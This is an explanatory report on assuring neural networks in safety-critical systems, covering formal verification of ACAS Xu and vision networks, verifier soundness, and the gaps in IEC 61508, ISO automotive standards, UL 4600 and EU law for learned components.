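Splitting the problem at *x* = 1/2 recovers the exact answer. Below 1/2, both units output 0, so the difference is 0. Above 1/2, both output 2*x* − 1, and a verifier that keeps this expression can calculate (2*x* − 1) − (2*x* − 1) = 0. A verifier that tracks only intervals would still get a range of −1 to 1 for the upper half, even after the split.

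A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Verifiers therefore split into cases as little as they can, and first try enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, with *z* = 2*x* − 1, the output of each unit is at most (*z* + 1)/2 = *x* and at least *z*/2 = *x* − 1/2. The difference then lies between −1/2 and 1/2. This range is half as wide as the interval bound and needs no splitting.

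Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine such bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The tool looks for a quick counterexample by nudging an input in whatever direction brings the output closer to breaking the property.
2. If it finds none, it calculates straight-line bounds for the whole network and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them.
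3. If the bounds leave the question open, it splits a unit into its two cases, or cuts the input region in half, and calculates new bounds for each part.
4. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Katz and colleagues found that after they had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often settled the rest without further splitting.

### ACAS Xu and its lookup table

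Most of this research has used one example, ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table.

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers downsampled it by a factor of about 180. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare this with the 512 megabytes of memory in the latest versions of one flight management computer. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes, with one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Each network has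 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds.

Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks that accept a continuous range of inputs, and used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties.

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (the lowest score wins) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
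| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent within a particular region | Each proved for 1 network |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out |
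| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample |

Proving property 1 took about 110 hours in total, and proving property 6 for a single network took 50 hours. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds each. One, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, but proof is now practical for networks of this size.

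A counterexample can result from a fault in the network or in the property. Checking property 8 had exposed a real disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. For property 2, the developers judged the property to be at fault, because they considered the networks' behaviour acceptable given that the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. A single counterexample also does not show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes a way to measure this and reports that one of the networks violates property 2 in at least 2.35% of the region.

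### Collisions despite the proofs

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Property 3 requires some turn when the intruder is dead ahead, but a network could satisfy it by alternating between left and right turns until the aircraft collided. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a guarantee of safety must also cover how the aircraft move between advisories. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

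Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such a proof by working backwards from every state that counts as a collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. They divided these states into small blocks and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks to see which of those earlier positions would have produced the advisory that led to the collision, and repeated this second by second. If they could trace a collision back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.

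To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. When the rounded system failed, they rounded more finely until they found cases in which the original networks also led to a collision. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded version safe for a narrower range of speeds of the aircraft carrying the system.

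Their result applies to an early prototype, not to a system in service, but it shows that a network can satisfy sensible properties about single decisions and still fail at its purpose. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that, in situations that require a manoeuvre, the networks give the same advisory as the table only 57% to 70% of the time, which is one likely reason for the failure. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. A high average accuracy had hidden them because most situations require no manoeuvre.

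### Falling back on the table

Engineers can keep the parts of the table that the network may get wrong. In the original version of this hybrid design, known as a safety net, they divide the input space into boxes and use a verifier to check whether the network agrees with the table throughout each box. If the verifier cannot confirm this, they store the table's entry for that box. In flight, the system uses the table entry if the current situation falls in a stored box, and the network otherwise.

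Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study that did this for 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude. In the study's smallest design, the network agreed with the table in 95.4% of cases. The stored part of the table took up 162 kilobytes, but the network took up about 122 megabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the original 45 networks.

Christensen and colleagues built their own version for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system. They ran each network at every point in the table and stored the points where it was wrong. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units matched at least 97% of the data. Together, the network and the stored points were nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

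This check covers the table's grid points, while the boxes in the earlier study also covered the space between them. A real intruder will usually be between grid points, so the guarantee holds in flight only if the system first rounds each measurement to the grid. The tables for the full systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this experiment.

The guarantee can be complete because the table specifies the right answer for every situation, but any bad advisory in the table carries over to the hybrid. Where a trustworthy table exists, this is the strongest assurance anyone has given a learned component. It doesn't depend on the quality of the network, because a poor network only makes the stored part larger.

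### The 2026 verification competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe compares verifiers on a common set of problems each year. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reached an answer on 3,164 of them, or 94%, but 37% of those answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. One group of small text classifiers supplied 1,080 of the problems, and without it the share answered falls to 91%.

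| Group of problems | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, large network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

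Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. SMIRK's pedestrian detector, with about 7.5 million weights, is well within the range of sizes in the table. The vision transformers are far smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound. In some of the problems for the largest network, only one pixel may change. No tool proved any property for traffic signs.

These shares also do not estimate how many ordinary images a tool could verify, because the people who propose the problems choose the images. For the photographs in 100 categories, they removed those that a basic method could already verify.

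Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition includes networks trained this way on small photographs in ten categories. The better network for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% of the images safe from such changes. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best figures were 58% and 35%, and an accuracy of 58% is too low for a pedestrian detector to be useful.

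### Errors in the verifier

A proof from a faulty verifier is unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, but most came from an unfinished tool that reported its counterexamples wrongly.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. A false proof would probably have gone unnoticed here, because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples from this group.

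The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without an incorrect answer, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. For a safety case, this record is only test evidence about the verifier. It would be better if each tool produced a proof that a small, separate program could check, because an assessor would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

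Most proofs also assume that the network calculates exactly, but real computers round numbers. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and drops the 1. If it subtracts before it adds, the answer is 1. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they could not guarantee their results against rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) gave counterexamples to results from two verifiers.

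Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain this trick, but a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier may have to rule it out. Engineers can also require a safety margin larger than any rounding error, but they must then determine the largest possible error on the vehicle's processor. Szász and colleagues argue that guaranteeing how the deployed network behaves takes much more computation. The grid check for the hybrid design avoids the problem if engineers run it on the aircraft's own computer, because they then observe the rounded results directly.

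### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's properties use distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write them as formulas. Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian in pixels, so engineers cannot state the property they most want to prove about a detector.

Most proofs about images therefore concern a substitute called local robustness. Engineers take an image **x**₀ that a person has labelled, and require the network to give the same label to every image **x** in which no value differs by more than a small amount ε:

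|*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every value *i*

The vision transformers in the competition had to tolerate changes of one brightness step in 255. Each image has 3,072 values, and each value can go up, go down or stay the same, so one proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images, which all look the same to a person. If a pedestrian takes one step to the side, the pixels along her outline change by much more than one brightness step, and the proof no longer applies.

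A robust network can also be wrong. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" passes every robustness check on images of pedestrians, but it would make the car brake constantly. The National Academies observe that existing methods cover only narrow kinds of alteration and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

### Attempts to state perception properties

Several groups in the competition come closer to a real perception requirement.

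- *Generated images.* A second network, the generator, draws a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The property says that the network under test must estimate that distance correctly, within a small error. The winning tool proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.
- *Camera movement.* A detailed three-dimensional scan of a room shows how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns. The winning tool proved in 93 of 100 cases that the network still recognised the object, and found counterexamples in 6.
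- *Object detection.* In a much reduced version of the YOLO detector, at least one box must still find the object after small changes to the pixels. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 cases.

The generated images are the most promising of these, because they turn a question about thousands of pixels into one about five numbers, as in ACAS Xu. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover fog if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog. If the generator produces a vehicle at 20 metres when the input specifies 30, a correct estimate would count as an error. Someone has to show that the generated images match what a real camera would record, at present only by testing.

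The camera movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Covering a one-centimetre movement would require a range a thousand times wider. The property also lets each pixel vary independently within its limits, so it includes pictures that no camera could take, and some of the counterexamples may be such pictures.

Progress therefore depends on better descriptions of images as much as on faster verifiers. A model that generates images from a few physical quantities, such as a pedestrian's position, posture and lighting, would let engineers state a requirement in those terms, provided they had checked the model against real photographs. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, also allows properties that involve several runs of a network. Engineers could use it to require a detector that finds a pedestrian in one image to find her in the mirror image too, which would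 expose some mistakes without the need to define a pedestrian.

Engineers can prove things about the parts of a vehicle that work with distances and speeds. For example, if a network plans the braking, they might prove that it brakes in time whenever the world model places a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of her true position. They still have to test whether the world model is that accurate.

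## What road-vehicle, machinery and general safety standards require, and where they stop

An engineer with a proof, a test record or a guard still has to persuade an assessor, who will usually compare the evidence with a published standard. Suppose the engineer wants to use a camera and a neural network to stop a factory robot when a person comes too close. The robot can break bones, so stopping it is a safety function, and the hazard analysis puts that function at SIL 2. No current standard fully explains how a neural network can meet SIL 2.

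### The AI entry in IEC 61508

The usual starting point is IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. *AI at work* (2021) explains that ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety, refers engineers to IEC 61508 for questions about software. The software part of IEC 61508 grades techniques in tables, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" for each safety integrity level (SIL). Table A.2, on software architecture, has an entry for artificial intelligence.

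Some engineers read the entry as close to a ban. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, takes it to mean that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reads it more narrowly. It gives the full entry as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and the explanatory text describes software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. On this reading, the entry concerns AI that changes a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. It does not cover a network that recognises people as part of the system's normal function.

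This narrower reading fits the wording better. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because engineers may use such a technique if they explain why during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

However, the narrower reading leaves open what the engineer should do instead. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, finds the standard's tables insufficient for AI. It considers adding new tables for each kind of AI, but doubts that anyone can show in practice that the measures listed for SIL 2 would work as well on a network as the existing ones do on ordinary code.

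Railway engineers have a similar problem with their software standard, EN 50716, which has an entry for AI and machine learning in its architecture table. According to *Railway Applications*, a working group plans an amendment to clarify that the table mainly covers safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

### The third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists the third edition as in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

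The new edition deals with AI mostly by referring to other documents. It sorts software into three "technology classes". The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I software, and class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ. IEC (2026) lists ten significant changes to the software part, none of which mentions AI.

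Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, says the new edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but gives no detail. Its author does not consider the topic ready yet, and expects it to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also considers it an open question how much testing such algorithms need.

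### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

To find out which class the robot's camera network belongs to, the engineer has to turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. It first sorts AI by how it is used:

- *Level A.* The AI runs inside the safety system. It is at A1 if it can make the function's decisions automatically, and at A2 if it cannot.
- *Level B.* Engineers use the AI only to develop the system, for example to generate code. B1 and B2 make the same distinction about the finished function.
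- *Level C.* The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making a guard act more often.
- *Level D.* The AI is outside the safety function and designers have isolated it well enough that it has no effect.

The robot's camera network is at level A1. It would be at level C if it steered the robot instead and a conventional light barrier stopped the robot whenever somebody came near.

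The technology class depends on how well existing methods apply to the software. Engineers can develop class I software entirely under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II software, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra testing and monitoring, that cover what is missing. For class III, nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods.

A small decision tree that a reviewer can read might be in class I. The camera network is in class II if its tests, monitoring and data controls are sufficient, and in class III otherwise. The engineer therefore has to argue for the class rather than look it up, and under the draft third edition the class determines whether IEC 61508 covers the software.

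According to ISO/IEC (2024), the safety argument is easier when a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, because a model can then be transparent and fairly complete, and engineers can show that it is compatible with safety requirements. Developers often use AI because no such scientific model exists. For example, known chemistry relates a battery's charge to its voltage and current, but no comparable law relates the pixels in an image to whether a person is present.

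No one can certify a product against TR 5469. In certification, an independent body confirms that a product meets all the requirements of a scheme, but a technical report contains information rather than requirements. The report's stated purpose is to help developers by "fostering awareness" of properties, risks and methods. An engineer can cite it to explain a choice, but an assessor still has to decide whether the choice was good enough. Ladkin's (2024) commentary on the report, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

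### The planned successor, TS 22440

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which a joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing, is meant to take this further. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, but it has less standing than a full international standard. According to BSI, the series covers the same three situations as the report: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool.

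According to ISO/IEC records, Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers engineers to this series for class II software. If that edition is published before Part 3, engineers with a class II network will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

For machinery, ISO (2021) issued a technical report on how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment. It covers only machine learning designed to act within specific limits, and it also sets no requirements.

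### Three standards for one car

Car makers have more specific documents, which divide the work by the cause of the danger. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, shows how.

ISO 26262 applies to faults, such as a failed radar chip or a programmer's mistake in a car's braking code. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns dangers that arise without a fault, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. It requires engineers to look for functional insufficiencies, such as a sensor's limited range or a gap in the specification, and for the triggering conditions that make them dangerous. A neural network that misses a construction worker because none appeared in its training data also has a functional insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on the data and the training. A PAS is a "publicly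 available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the trained model, while ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function and to all the conventional parts, including ordinary code that prepares data for the model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving, as an overarching specification that builds on the other standards for cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback.

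None of the three car standards gives a maximum error rate for a network. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles they may use:

- the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces;
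- its benefits to safety outweigh any new risks;
- the risk is as low as reasonably practicable;
- the risk adds little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

These principles can lead to different answers. A braking system that prevents ten deaths and causes two meets the second principle, but it may fail the third if a better camera would have prevented one of the two deaths it caused at a reasonable price.

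### A hazard that an ASIL rating misses

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show why a car maker must do more than comply with ISO 26262. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception system checks whether the car is on a motorway. The hazard is that it mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway, and the car then offers hands-free driving on a road the function was not designed for.

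They rate the possible injury as severe, the exposure as low and the situation as normally controllable. Under ISO 26262, this combination gets no ASIL, only ordinary quality management, and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, as it does for any hazard that can cause injury and is not controllable in general.

Their argument is convincing for driver assistance, where low ratings often depend on an attentive driver. A driver who has just accepted the car's offer to take over the steering is less likely to notice that the offer was a mistake.

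### A battery estimator under the car standards

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging a full battery until it overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment. They left out ISO 21448 because the function uses no complex sensors such as cameras.

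They began with an architecture they call a safety cage, in which a conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. They then took the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, such as an offset, a stuck value or a reading outside the possible range, and assigned the measures against them to the monitor or the network. ISO 26262 covers the measures assigned to the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers those assigned to the network. The monitor handles only some of the failures, so the network must meet part of the safety requirement.

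For evidence about the network's share, the team tested a published network that estimates charge from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. They forced single bits of the input numbers to 0 or 1, as a permanent electronic fault might, and measured how much the estimates changed. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors. Forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, but these temperature faults affected the estimates least, so an engineer could not have predicted the effect from the size of the input error.

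Some faults stayed hidden for part of the test. The software scales each reading to lie between 0 and 1. One voltage fault leaves readings above 0.5 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. It had a significant effect only when the charge fell below about 44%, so a test on a well-charged battery would have missed it. A conventional check that readings lie between 0 and 1 would catch this particular error.

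The division of work is the study's most useful result, because an assessor can use it to see which standard applies to each part. The safety evidence is much weaker, and an assessor could not yet use it to decide whether the estimator was safe enough. The tests covered discharging at room temperature, but the worst hazard arises during charging. The team also set no limit on how wrong an estimate may be, and left the monitor's effectiveness to future work.

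### UL 4600 and the safety case

The US standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), lists for assessors the topics a manufacturer's safety case must discuss, including sensing, machine learning, maintenance and people who behave unexpectedly. The manufacturer must justify leaving out any required topic. It must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's argument still holds in service.

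Suppose a safety case assumes that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 miles. If the fleet meets this situation five times as often, the indicator shows, before anybody is hurt, that the assumption was wrong, and the manufacturer must revise that part of the argument.

The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular sensor. Braband and Schäbe observe that the 2019 draft covers what to argue but not how. They quote the draft's emphasis on "repeatable assessment of the thoroughness of a safety case" and its warning that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. A thorough case can therefore conform even if its argument turns out to be wrong.

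### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the robot's maker also has to obey the law. The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a government) must assess the product, even if the manufacturer has followed all the relevant European standards.

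The regulation also bars such machines from acting outside their defined task and space, and requires that people be able to correct them at any time. Makers must record data on the decisions of safety software and keep the data for a year.

The regulation does not make clear whether "self-evolving" covers only networks that keep learning after the robot is installed, or also frozen networks, whose behaviour comes from training but no longer changes. If it covers frozen networks, a notified body must assess the camera network. A cautious manufacturer would assume that it does until the authorities or a court settle the question.

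The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it does not define. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

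Without the amendment, the robot's maker could have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the amendment, the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Cars were already in a similar position because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle law.

### Rules for automated driving

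Much of that vehicle law comes from the United Nations. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation approve each type of car before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United States does not take part, and its manufacturers certify their own cars.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane and distance on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the benchmark for what is preventable is a competent and careful human driver. A broader regulation for automated driving went to the responsible UN forum for adoption in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service.

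The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a numerical limit, suggesting an indicative maximum of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the US rate for human drivers. Demonstrating compliance from operating records alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. The limit applies to the whole vehicle, and the rules do not divide it among components such as a pedestrian detector.

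| Document | Status in October 2026 | Scope | Legal force | Acceptance threshold for the learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; third edition at final vote | Electronic safety functions in any industry | Voluntary | No, only SIL limits for the whole function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | AI in, around or used to develop safety functions | None; information only | No |
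| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 a committee draft in April | As TR 5469 | Voluntary once published | Not final |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Voluntary | No |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Inadequate function without a fault | Voluntary | No, the manufacturer sets criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | No, the manufacturer derives requirements |
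| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Machinery, including self-evolving safety components | Binding in the EU | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | High-risk AI; cars and machinery through their own laws | Binding in the EU | No, accuracy must be "appropriate" |
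| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Automated lane keeping | Binding where countries apply it | No, only a standard for the whole system |

These standards can matter more than the word "voluntary" suggests. IEC 61508 is not a harmonised European standard, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with EU law. *AI at work* notes that engineers still often use it as a reference when no harmonised standard applies.

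### From accuracy to an integrity level

The clearest gap is between what engineers measure on a network and what defines a safety integrity level (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, says that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80% to 99%, which falls short of what SILs require. The conclusion is reasonable, but the two figures are in different units, because accuracy is a share of inputs and a SIL for a function in frequent use limits dangerous failures per hour.

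Converting a network's error rate into a failure rate per hour requires knowing how the machine is used. Suppose the camera network fails to stop the robot for 1% of the people who come too close. In a factory where someone comes too close once in 1,000 hours, the safety function fails about once in 100,000 hours, which is just short of SIL 1. If another factory uses the same network with the same accuracy, but someone comes too close once in ten hours, the function fails about once in 1,000 hours.

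Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, propose doing the conversion by treating the network's errors as random failures and allotting them part of the failure rate that the SIL allows for random hardware failures. At SIL 3, for example, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the hardware used 60% of that, the network could use the other 40%, or one failure in 25 million hours. If the network had to detect a person once every 1,000 hours, it could miss no more than one person in 25,000.

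This is the most practical proposal, but it treats the network's errors as random, while the standards class them as systematic. The network's error rate holds only for one mix of situations and can rise if, for example, the factory hires people who wear different clothes. A radar chip's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers understand how heat and vibration affect a chip much better than how new situations affect a network. Braband and Schäbe work through a simple classifier with two known statistical distributions, but call the example academic because in practice someone would have to justify those distributions.

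Abbaspour and colleagues' own example also shows the lack of an agreed method. They require the system that recognises motorways to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also want it to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, the system makes at least 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would then allow at least 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows only one.

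They suggest a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres for the whole function. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting the target would require that at most one in 1,000 false classifications causes an undesired event. They don't estimate how many would. They offer the numbers only as a proof of concept, but a manufacturer could put similar ones in a real safety case, and an assessor would find nothing in any standard to show that they conflict.

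### Credit for an imperfect guard

The standards do let developers count guards toward safety. ISO 26262's decomposition rule allows them to assign the full ASIL to a conventional guard if it can meet the requirement alone. TR 5469 also discusses supervision, switching and redundancy as ways to control an AI component.

The gap concerns monitors that catch only some errors, as most monitors for perception do. Skoglund and colleagues warn that a complex component keeps some of the safety requirements if its monitor cannot handle all of its failures. There is no agreed rule for how strict those requirements should be. Even if a monitor is measured to catch 90% of a network's dangerous errors, ISO 26262 doesn't allow the engineer to lower the network's ASIL by one step on that basis.

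Industries also differ on how much assurance a network needs when its guard is complete. In a car, the network can then be developed under ordinary quality management, while current aviation practice requires at least DAL C. The same guarded network would therefore need much more evidence in an aircraft than in a car.

### Re-approval after retraining

Most of the documents require a changed network to be checked again. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance.

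It is less clear how much of the old evidence still counts after retraining. Suppose the robot's maker has tested the camera network on 30,000 recorded approaches and 300 live ones with a moving robot, then retrains the network to recognise people in a new reflective uniform. Rerunning the recordings takes a few hours, and any sensible assessor would ask for that. Repeating all 300 live tests might take weeks. One assessor might accept 30 live tests with the new uniform, while another might want all 300 repeated because retraining can change every weight.

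Learning in use makes this problem worse because, as ISO/IEC warns, it undermines the earlier verification. For now, the simplest defence is to freeze the network and approve each version.

### Flexible standards and unequal judgements

Many safety engineers defend the lack of fixed thresholds because methods for assuring networks are changing quickly, and a detailed rule can become outdated or mislead people. For example, the AI entry in IEC 61508 was meant for fault correction, but engineers later applied it to a technology its writers had not considered. Much of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 fitted networks poorly for the same reason. The ExamAI project therefore recommends assurance cases, which let engineers explain why their evidence suits their own system.

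Chen and colleagues similarly consider it difficult to justify a car in which one network does most of the driving by standards alone, because validated standards and guidance for such systems do not yet exist. One of them works for Wayve, which develops this kind of software, and the view also suits a manufacturer that needs approval before the standards are ready.

Critics object that without thresholds, two assessors may judge similar products differently. One might reject SMIRK's case because a limit rose from 1% to 3%, while another might accept a good explanation for the change. Manufacturers could then look for the more lenient assessor, and a factory worker's protection would depend on which assessor the manufacturer chose.

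Safety-case methods only partly prevent this. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. They also report that the popular notation for these arguments shows how claims fit together but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. They favour Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby that requires engineers to record possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. This helps an assessor find the weak points, but the assessor still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

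The defence is sound for methods but much less persuasive for results. Nobody knows the best way to train or test a pedestrian detector, so a standard that prescribed a method would probably prescribe the wrong one. But a standard could leave the method open and still require every manufacturer to report the same quantity, such as dangerous misses per encounter in specified conditions, with an upper confidence limit. Assessors could then compare products before anyone agreed on a pass mark.

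The objection also needs evidence, because the standards don't show how much assessors disagree. Researchers could give the same safety case, such as SMIRK's published one, to a dozen assessors working separately, and record how many would approve it and on what conditions.
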